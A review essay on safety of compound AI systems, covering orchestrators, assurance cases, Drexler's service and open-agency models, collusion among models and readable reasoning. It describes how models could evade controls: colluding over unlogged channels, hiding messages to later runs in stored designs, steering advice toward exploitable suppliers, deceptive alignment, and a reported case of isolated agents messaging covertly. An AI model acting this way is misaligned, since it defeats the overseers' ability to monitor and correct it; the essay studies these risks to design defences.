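Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that safety is undecidable for agents that combine a language model with a general-purpose computer. No algorithm can always predict whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's context and running time are limited, an algorithm can answer the question in principle, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in general. Franco and Gershenson also find that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe in a group.

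These results rule out a checker that works for every agent, but not proofs about one agent with a few fixed tools. They give designers a reason not to let a component run arbitrary code if they hope to prove something about it.

Models can also fail as a group without reaching any forbidden capability. *Position* (2026), a paper on how the connections between models affect safety and fairness, reports that a system's output can change dramatically when the same models respond in a different order. An early judgement can also spread through the group whether or not it is correct. A system can even satisfy a measure of fairness by failing at its task, as a lending system would if it treated all groups of applicants equally by rejecting everyone. Testing each model alone would not reveal these problems.

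### Faults beneath the orchestrator

A proof about the orchestrator usually describes its source code. Running that code also requires libraries, device drivers, an operating system and hardware, which someone else usually built. In *SoK*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) survey threats to compound AI systems at the application, software and hardware layers. Anyone relying on such a system must trust chip manufacturers, cloud providers and the developers of outside software, as well as the owners of the models. The researchers consider it impractical to rely on verifying all the software, because there is so much of it, it changes constantly, and the interactions between libraries are hard to model.

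*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) adds that defences built into models do not address ordinary software and hardware flaws, and that flaws in different layers can combine to cause harm that no single flaw would cause. The same problem of composition therefore extends to parts that do not appear in the designer's diagram.

At the electricity company, a proof might show that the monitor refuses an email whenever the note's label excludes the recipient. The proof assumes that the label in memory is the one the orchestrator wrote, that no other program can read the note, and that email can leave only through the monitor. A faulty library or chip could make any of these assumptions false without any change to the orchestrator's code. The proof would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to the running system.

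Designers can reduce this risk by running the monitor as a small separate program with few libraries, so they have to trust less code. They cannot remove the risk completely, because the monitor still depends on the computer it runs on.

The assumption that components are isolated from one another can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI test agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an August report for the evaluation organisation METR. Isolation has to be enforced and tested. A company can enforce it by giving each component its own credentials and blocking every network connection that is not on an approved list.

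One way to test for leaks between components is to put a unique phrase in a dummy customer record, run the system, and search for the phrase in everything the other components received or stored. Finding the phrase reveals a leak, but its absence doesn't rule one out, because a model may have paraphrased the record. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a similar test for attacks, which involves inserting them at different points in a system and measuring how far they spread. In NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, the risks clustered at particular points, so designers know where to put their defences.

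### Making the case for a whole system

Proofs, tests and reviews each cover only some of the ways a system can fail. Engineers of safety-critical systems combine them in an assurance case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system has the properties it needs. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that testing is not enough for AI systems either, and that engineers also need to know how the system works, how it fails, and why it has its critical properties.

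For the electricity company, the main claim might be that no customer's details reach an outsider without permission. The argument could rest on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything derived from a record keeps its label | A proof about the orchestrator, and tests of every store | A component that returns plain text |
| Every outgoing message passes through the monitor | Network rules, and attempts to send messages by other routes | A connection that nobody listed |
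| The labels name the right readers | A review by the people responsible for the data | A source with the wrong label |
| The software and hardware underneath work as assumed | Security updates, and records of past faults | A flaw that nobody has found |

Writing the argument out shows which claims have weak support. For example, a proof may establish much of the first claim but provide no evidence for the third. The written argument also shows which evidence the company needs to collect again if someone replaces the store.

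Bloomfield and Rushby propose that the right method depends strongly on the ratio of conventional software to AI. A self-driving car contains a lot of traditional engineering, so its engineers can treat the AI components as untrusted black boxes and check or guard them from outside while the car is running. For a system with a specific purpose, such as logistics, engineers can identify the possible harms and work out how dependable the system needs to be.

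The case is harder to make for a general-purpose language model with some instructions and a few tools. A correct answer may be difficult to define or recognise, and an outside check will often need more AI. Developers then tend to rely on making the model itself trustworthy, which Bloomfield and Rushby think rarely provides credible assurance. They want designers to aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

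This two-page position paper offers no measurements to support the claim about the ratio. Counting code could also be misleading, and it is more useful to ask which actions the model's output can affect. The mail program described earlier has only a few lines of code and leaves most of the work to a model, yet the model cannot change the recipient. A much larger program could let a model choose the recipient of every message.

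### What code can verify and what it cannot

Even a system with no forbidden route can produce bad results. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) therefore distinguishes structural integrity from semantic safety. Structural integrity means the system followed the required process, for example by running the approved steps and producing output in the right format. Ordinary code can verify this. Semantic safety depends on meaning, such as whether a text is harmful or a judgement suits its context. Fixed rules cannot fully capture meaning, so ElBendary assigns this assessment to models and classifiers, which may be wrong.

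In the proposed architecture, each operation has a contract that states its inputs, the conditions that must hold before and after it, and when to involve a person. An agent proposes a plan, a separate program checks the plan against the contract, the agent acts, and the program checks the result. Engineers mark each condition as structural or semantic when they write the contract.

ElBendary illustrates this with a system that screens job applications. It can advance or reject a candidate, or pass the application to a person. The contract lets the system consider skills, experience and certifications but not protected attributes, such as ethnicity. Code can confirm that the result is one of the three permitted outcomes and that the list of factors contains nothing forbidden. It cannot detect subtle bias through a proxy, such as a postcode that correlates with ethnicity. It also cannot detect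 whether a line planted in a résumé made the system advance a candidate it would otherwise have rejected, because both outcomes are permitted.

Checking a list of the factors behind a decision also has limits. If the model supplies the list, it may not match what influenced the decision. Having the orchestrator remove forbidden information before the model sees the application gives a firmer guarantee, but a graduation date left in the application can still reveal a candidate's approximate age.

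ElBendary acknowledges a weakness in how the two kinds of safety interact: hostile text may cause a model to write correctly formatted output that still exploits a gap in the structural checks. The paper gives reasoned arguments rather than formal proofs, and ElBendary had not tested a prototype.

ElBendary's argument that agents cannot secretly coordinate seems to fail. It holds that the checker would detect an unauthorised exchange by comparing each agent's account of its plan with a log. But if agents communicate over a channel that the log does not record, and leave the exchange out of their accounts, the accounts and the log will match. The checker can detect the exchange only if something else monitors that channel.

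### Twenty-seven exchanges for one question

*A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) offers a general plan for dividing a company's system into ten areas of responsibility, including identity checks, coordination, model access, stored knowledge and actions. Four rules keep certain responsibilities apart. For example, the part that decides to request an action must not be the part that authorises and carries it out.

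The design was tested with an assistant for investment managers. In one example, a manager asks about the carbon intensity of a portfolio of four semiconductor companies and which of them contribute most. The model looks up how to calculate the measure and requests a figure for each company. One company has no revenue data, so a separate service calculates the average for the other 80% of the portfolio. The result is 163.59 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per million dollars of revenue, and Micron accounts for 84% of it. Answering the question takes 27 messages between components, counting each request and reply separately.

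The separation allows several useful checks. Ordinary software passes the company figures to the calculation service, so the model cannot alter them. Before the answer goes out, the orchestrator confirms that every number in it appeared in the question or in a tool's result. In 21 runs, the orchestrator sent back four drafts because they contained figures that the model had worked out itself. But this check does not confirm that each figure is matched to the right company, so an answer that swapped two companies' figures would pass.

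The system checks trades more strictly. If the manager submits one that breaks the fund's rules and asks for an exception, the system holds it until an authorised person other than the submitter approves it. In tests, the system rejected the submitter's own approval even when that person was authorised to approve other people's trades. The prototype was not connected to a trading system, so it recorded approved trades without executing them.

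Yu and colleagues built the assistant around their own boundaries, so their tests show that software can enforce those boundaries, but not that this division is better than another. They also did not compare the overhead of the 27 exchanges with that of a simpler design. They note that physically separating the components adds delay and more ways to fail. The system must also pass on the user's identity and permissions correctly at every exchange.

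They warn that a boundary in the design is a security boundary only if the components on each side have separate credentials and privileges and one can fail without taking down the other. Even then, separation alone does not keep data confidential, because data can still leave through text sent to an outside model provider, long-term memory, or operating logs. If the electricity company logged every exchange in full so that its auditors could look for leaks, the log would also contain the customer's medical details, and the company would have to control who could read it.

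## Compound systems as a route to safe advanced AI

The systems described so far do work that people could also do and check. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks a similar structure could make it safe to use AI that is far more capable than people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025), he recalls discussing the core of the idea around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, who urged him to publish it. The idea was that people could get trustworthy answers from untrustworthy AI systems, as long as the systems checked one another and did not cooperate.

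The argument has three premises: people can limit the scope and duration of most useful tasks, the models that do these tasks don't need to share a memory, and independent models can catch each other's mistakes and deceptions. If all three hold, people can use a model without first proving that it has good aims.

### Limiting what a problem-solver knows

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) deliberately assumes a bad situation. In this scenario, AI systems can already design better AI systems, nobody understands how these systems work inside, companies will use them anyway, and nobody has a full solution to the dangers of a superintelligent agent.

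His answer depends on separating the ability to learn from the knowledge already learned. An infant has plenty of the first and little of the second. Drexler would give the opaque AI a design task, which is to find the shortest program that can still learn whatever its teachers choose to teach it. "MDL" stands for minimum description length. If L(A) is the length of a full description of program A, the task is to

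minimise L(A), provided that A passes every test of learning.

The shortest learner would leave out vocabulary, because it takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later. The learner could not then work out the missing words, because logic does not determine what English speakers call water. The same is true of history, most of biology, and any detailed plan to act in the outside world, since such a plan has to contain facts about that world.

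Engineers would then teach different subjects to separate copies of the learner and record what they taught. One copy might learn to design hypersonic aircraft without learning anything about politics. Each task would start from the same saved version of the system, so nothing learned in one task could carry over to the next.

Drexler outlines an engineering service built this way. One component talks to the customer and exchanges sketches, and another turns the result into a formal specification. Other components generate designs, test them in simulation and store the good ones in a catalogue. The component that talks to the customer does no engineering, and the design components work from a physical description of the task.

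He admits that it can be extremely hard to judge how much a capable system could infer from a sample of everyday information. He also warns that individually safe specialists can combine into a dangerous system. Spera later proved a theorem about this problem.

Developers train language models on a large share of everything ever written, so a model that designs aircraft has also learned about politics and about how companies monitor AI. An orchestrator can select what such a model sees during a task, but it cannot remove what the model learned in training. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) suggests that developers could filter the training data of a model that directs others, and let that model consult outside sources selectively.

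### General ability as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) no longer requires each component to have limited knowledge. A translation system needs to understand sport, chemistry and human motives to translate well, but translating is all it does. A component can therefore have broad knowledge and still perform a narrow task.

In his comprehensive AI services (CAIS) model, Drexler describes general intelligence as a collection of services rather than the single agent people often picture. Together, the services can do any task, including developing a new service when none of the existing ones will do. Services that design and test AI would speed up AI research without any single system having to rewrite itself.

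Each service delivers a result with limited time and resources. Drexler argues that strong optimisation makes such a system safer. Racing car designers leave out passenger seats because seats would slow the car. Similarly, if computing time is expensive, training should favour a translation system that uses none of it on unrelated plans.

This argument depends on unrelated abilities being a drawback, but for language models they mostly have not been. Training on a broad range of data has made the models better at many separate tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later critique, argues that the 2019 report neglected foundation models, the large models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. Drexler concedes that he had no idea how strong and general language models would become.

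That history weakens the premise about independent checking. Many of today's "services" are the same model given different instructions, so they share its knowledge and probably many of its blind spots.

Another claim in the 2019 report has held up better. Drexler points out that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages. Let s be a secret, M everything the component has received that depends on s, and Y its output. Then

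I(s; Y) ≤ I(s; M),

where I again measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality holds for any model, including a hostile one. But M has to include the training data as well as the context. A hostile model cannot reveal an alarm code that it never saw, but it may know a great deal about how alarms work.

A system's requests to other services also show what it is working on. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it started using services for making neurotoxins, that should trigger a warning. An orchestrator that routes all these requests can record them even if nobody understands the model that made them.

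### Proposing, judging and acting

In an essay on what he calls the open agency model, Drexler describes how such services could work together on a large project, like building a factory or developing a drug. He contrasts this with a unitary agent, which has its own goals, plans in private and carries out the plans itself.

1. People describe what they want, and several different models propose plans.
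2. Other models criticise and compare the proposals.
3. People choose a plan with the help of those criticisms.
4. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule.
5. Separate monitors assess the results, and people revise the plan in response.

In a system that plans a factory, the model that proposes a site would not sign contracts. A separate agent would sign them, with a list of approved suppliers and a spending limit, and would have no say over the site. The system discards most proposals, so a disguised harmful plan would have to be chosen over rival proposals and pass the critics' review.

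Drexler thinks this arrangement eases several problems in AI safety. An agent with its own goals may resist attempts to change them, whereas a planning model gets its goal from each request, and the next request can set a different one. Plans have to be explicit because other components must act on them. Reviewers can reject a badly explained plan, but even an explicit plan can leave out the real reason for a step.

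The essay describes roles but does not specify which systems fill them. In Drexler's words, "division of labor does not imply division of competence," so very capable models could fill every role. People in an organisation could also coordinate the roles. A compound system with a conventional orchestrator is one way to build an open agency, with the advantage that code enforces the boundaries between the roles.

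### What code can enforce on a model with wrong aims

Drexler's restrictions are meant to limit the harm from a model that has acquired an aim in training that its developers did not intend, such as gaining access to more computers, even if nobody detects the aim. The orchestrator can enforce part of each restriction, and the rest depends on the models.

| Restriction | What the orchestrator can enforce | What depends on the models |
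|---|---|---|
| The task has limits | Deadlines, budgets and the number of calls | Whether a model's aims extend beyond the task |
| The model sees less | Which data enters its context | What it learned in training and what it can infer |
| The model keeps less | A fresh context and the same saved model for every task | Whether it hides messages to itself in work that the system stores |
| The model acts through readable channels | A check on every output, and a fixed format | Whether a plan means what it appears to mean |
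| Other models check its work | A review of every plan, by reviewers who cannot message one another | Whether the reviewers notice a problem and report it |

The hostile model might use its plans for the factory to try to get into the factory's control system. It has never seen the passwords, cannot install anything, and has no memory of which critics rejected its last attempt. But its plan can recommend a supplier whose software has a little-known flaw, and give good reasons for the choice. The orchestrator cannot distinguish this plan from any other. The restrictions leave the model able to do harm only through its advice, and code cannot judge how good that advice is.

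A model that starts afresh each time could still leave a message for its next run by hiding it in a design that the system saves to the catalogue. Drexler proposes storing designs in a compact standard form for efficiency and generality. This would also leave less room for hidden messages.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay that draws his recent work together, Drexler argues that bounded tasks do not lead a system to seek power. Researchers worry that an agent with almost any open-ended goal would try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it reach the goal. A task that must be finished on time and under budget gives a system no such reason to seek power, but a model with an aim of its own might use the task to pursue that aim. Drexler lists "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during training to pursue other aims later, among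 the risks that remain. He regards it as a problem for engineers and regulators to solve, not an inevitable result of high capability.

### Tasks that do not divide and parts that are too capable

Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), poses a dilemma for this approach. It is harder to be sure that more capable services are safe, but less capable services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

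Ngo doubts that many complex tasks divide cleanly. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went. He could not see how a service for understanding ideas would pass this impression to a service for writing essays. He accepts that an AI system may consist of modules, but he objects to requiring that people understand each module's job and the messages between modules, because systems that learn their own internal structure tend to perform better.

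The open agency model partly addresses this because it doesn't require competence to be divided. A single model can understand the ideas and write the whole essay, as long as something else decides whether to publish it. Authority is usually easier to divide than thought, and companies divide it whenever one employee prepares a payment and another approves it.

But this answer chooses one side of Ngo's dilemma by making each part very capable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superhuman AI, puts the objection more bluntly. He expects that designers who split intelligence into narrow services will either lose what makes it powerful or leave one service with enough general ability to bring back the whole alignment problem. Drexler replies that his case does not require limited intelligence. It rests on his claim that very capable systems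 can check one another without colluding.

This reply doesn't remove the difficulty that Soares describes, but people now need to establish only that the reviewers will stop a harmful plan, not that the planning model has good aims. This may be much easier when people can test the plan, for example by simulating a circuit design. To judge a twenty-year economic strategy, however, the reviewers need about as much insight as the planner, and people then have to ask whether they can trust the reviewers.

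Ngo raises a similar worry about the overseer that combines the services. To handle any new task, it would need broad knowledge and the ability to make complex plans and follow them over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. A conventional orchestrator avoids this danger when a person can write the steps in advance. For other tasks, a model has to plan the steps, and the fence theorem described earlier assumes that this model is honest.

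### Whether the models would collude

The argument depends on the models not colluding against the people who use them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* includes a revised version of the 2019 report's section listing what makes collusion easier or harder.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | Little, since part of the group is enough | The scheme fails |
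| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Communication | Any model can reach any other | Messages pass through a few fixed channels |
| Repetition | Many rounds in which models see each other's actions | Single decisions that the others mostly do not see |
| Shared knowledge | Everyone knows the situation | Each model knows only its part |

Drexler argues that good engineering favours the right-hand column anyway. Designers want varied proposals, critics that look for different faults, and components that depend on one another as little as possible.

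The first two conditions work together. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if every critic fails to object, and each critic independently fails to do so with probability 0.9. The plan gets past five critics 59% of the time and past twenty critics 12% of the time. If a majority vote decides instead, adding critics of this kind makes the plan more likely to succeed. The orchestrator can enforce the rule that one objection stops a plan, but if each critic wrongly objects to 5% of good plans, twenty independent critics will stop 64% of them.

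The calculation also fails if the critics are copies of one model, because they may all accept the plan for the same reason, making twenty critics no better than one. This can happen without collusion, as in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, where all five debating agents settled on the same wrong answer. Drexler accepts that some designs should count copies as a single source. He would give the roles of proposer and critic to different systems, and rerun offline copies from saved states to see whether their behaviour changes. However, the few companies that make leading models train them on much of the same text, so even models from different companies may not be very independent.

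Critics also object that systems much more capable than people would recognise their shared interest and cooperate, whatever incentives their designers had set up. The systems might not even need to communicate, if each could predict what the others would do. Drexler replies that nobody has spelled out the assumptions behind this argument. He also says that such systems would correctly predict that some of the others had opposed roles, which would make deception risky.

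Drexler has the logically easier case to make, because he needs to show only that some arrangements prevent collusion, while his opponents claim that none do. But a designer has to know whether a particular arrangement prevents it, and Drexler's list does not provide a test. Even people who find his case convincing for large and varied groups doubt that it applies when two highly capable models compete, as in a debate in front of a human judge.

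Communication is the condition that software can control most directly, and recent experience suggests that it is easy to get wrong. In July 2026, the isolation of OpenAI's test agents failed, which shows that a boundary in the design may not exist in the running system, though it doesn't show that models with opposed roles would collude.

### Two proposals that rely less on critics

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, has proposed an "open agency architecture" that replaces much of the criticism with proof. People and AI systems first write a formal model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of acceptable outcomes. A powerful AI then searches for a plan, and a program checks the plan against both.

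The search can use methods that nobody understands, because they affect how quickly the AI finds a plan but not whether the check is correct. This addresses Soares's objection more directly than Drexler does. The most capable component can have any aims, as long as the checker accepts only plans that meet the specification.

The difficult part is then writing an accurate formal model. If the model leaves out the effect of a chemical on groundwater, a plan that poisons the water can pass the check. Dalrymple acknowledges that people would struggle to write such a model without help from AI. He has called the proposal a compromise, or a contingency plan, in case advanced AI arrives before researchers know how to align it fully.

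Conjecture, an AI company in London, calls its approach "cognitive software". Developers would write down how to reason through a task, as programmers write an algorithm, and models would carry out steps small enough for people to follow. Drexler's design mainly restricts what passes between capable components, while Conjecture also wants people to be able to understand the reasoning within a task. Ngo's objection applies more strongly to Conjecture's approach, because people may be unable to write down a method for many tasks.

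### Competition from less restricted agents

A safe design does little good if everyone uses something else. Ngo expects companies to remove people from the process once those people slow it down. If a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on the way another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The AI services may then merge into one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

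In the 2019 report, Drexler argues that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. People can also guide and monitor AI research from outside its main cycle without approving each step. This is plausible for a factory, where a week of review does little harm compared with a bad decision, but less so for defending a computer network, where an attack may be over before anyone has read the options.

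His 2025 case for the commercial strength of compound systems is about cost. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he starts from the rule that the computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the amount of training data. Developers usually increase the data in step with the parameters, so for N parameters

training cost ∝ N × N = N².

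The budget for a model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. Together, the smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters as the large one, but much of that capacity would be duplicated because they would all need some of the same basic knowledge. Drexler's comparison also leaves out the cost of the experts and special data that each specialist model needs, which he expects AI tools to reduce.

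Drexler believes the shift to compound systems has already happened, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes them as dominant and orchestration as central. He offers little support for this. The later essay cites the 2024 Berkeley post by Zaharia and colleagues. The industry figures in the earlier essay come from an AI-written summary that Drexler had not verified, and he tells readers not to cite the figures as facts.

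Many of the systems Drexler has in mind also lack a conventional orchestrator. One of his examples is Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. The growth of such systems is evidence that combining components is useful, but not that companies are choosing human-readable control logic. Drexler himself warns that a model specialised in orchestration could direct enormous resources with few abilities of its own.

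If Drexler's economic argument is right and cheap specialists can together match an expensive model, limits on computing power become a weaker way for governments to restrain dangerous AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence: LLMs + 4 years*, an update to the 2019 report, he accepts that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably. He does not expect open agencies to prevent this by being more popular. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that people should use them to build strong defences, since even a perfect alignment method would not stop someone careless or malicious from building a harmful system. Drexler acknowledges that this may require human coordination that could be hard to achieve.

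### When one model absorbs the system

A compound system can also lose its advantage when the next model learns to do the same job alone. CSET's *AI System to Model Innovation* calls this "system-to-model innovation" and finds it has driven progress in several areas over the past decade.

DeepMind's original AlphaGo used one network to suggest Go moves and another to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo Zero combined the two in a single network, although ordinary code still ran the search through possible moves. Similarly, users found that language models gave better answers when prompted to work step by step, and OpenAI later trained o1 to reason this way without being told. CSET also mentions models that have taken over some document retrieval. In turn, a better model can improve the compound systems that use it.

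Designers should therefore expect models to take over the work of components that exist only to improve their reasoning, such as prompts that break a problem into steps. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents help less when a single agent is already capable, which is consistent with this.

A security boundary is different, because its guarantee comes from code outside the model. A model that learned the rules might follow them almost perfectly, but without that code there would be no guarantee. So the orchestrator may eventually do less, mostly managing permissions, labels and approvals, while the models do more of the planning.

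Absorption does weaken the engineering case for these boundaries. When models were weak, splitting a task often improved the result, so safety was a by-product of good engineering. If a single model can do the whole task better in one context, a company that keeps the boundary has to accept a worse or slower result. Drexler's claim that safe designs are also the natural ones would then hold for fewer tasks.

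### Reasoning that people can read

The change from prompted steps to trained reasoning also affects how much of the reasoning people can read. A program that requests each step in a separate call can store the steps, check them and show them to another model. When a model reasons by itself, its developer decides whether anyone else sees the reasoning, and training may change how closely the text reflects what the model is doing.

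Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2023 that agents built from readable model calls are safer than equally capable single models. If a system reaches the same ability with a weaker model and a more elaborate program around it, people can follow more of the process. They also have less need to train the model on final results alone, which can reward methods nobody would approve of.

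The comparison assumes equal ability, but developers may not be able to choose between equally able systems. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did far better when the harness preserved its private reasoning than when it could carry forward only readable notes. In September 2026, OpenAI also said that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Christiano's argument still favours readable agents, but the most capable models are moving away from the readability it depends on.

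Drexler regards explicit interfaces as one of the main safety advantages of compound systems, but his *Orchestrating Intelligence* predicts that models will stop exchanging text and instead pass each other vectors, the lists of numbers that represent meaning inside a network. This would be faster and might lose less information, but a reviewer could not read the messages, and an orchestrator could not check them for forbidden instructions.

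Limits on what each model receives would still work, because a component cannot reveal a secret it never had, whether it writes in English or in numbers. Limits on tools would also work, as long as consequential actions still go through calls in a fixed format. But people would lose the ability to look at a plan as it passes between models and ask why it includes a particular supplier.
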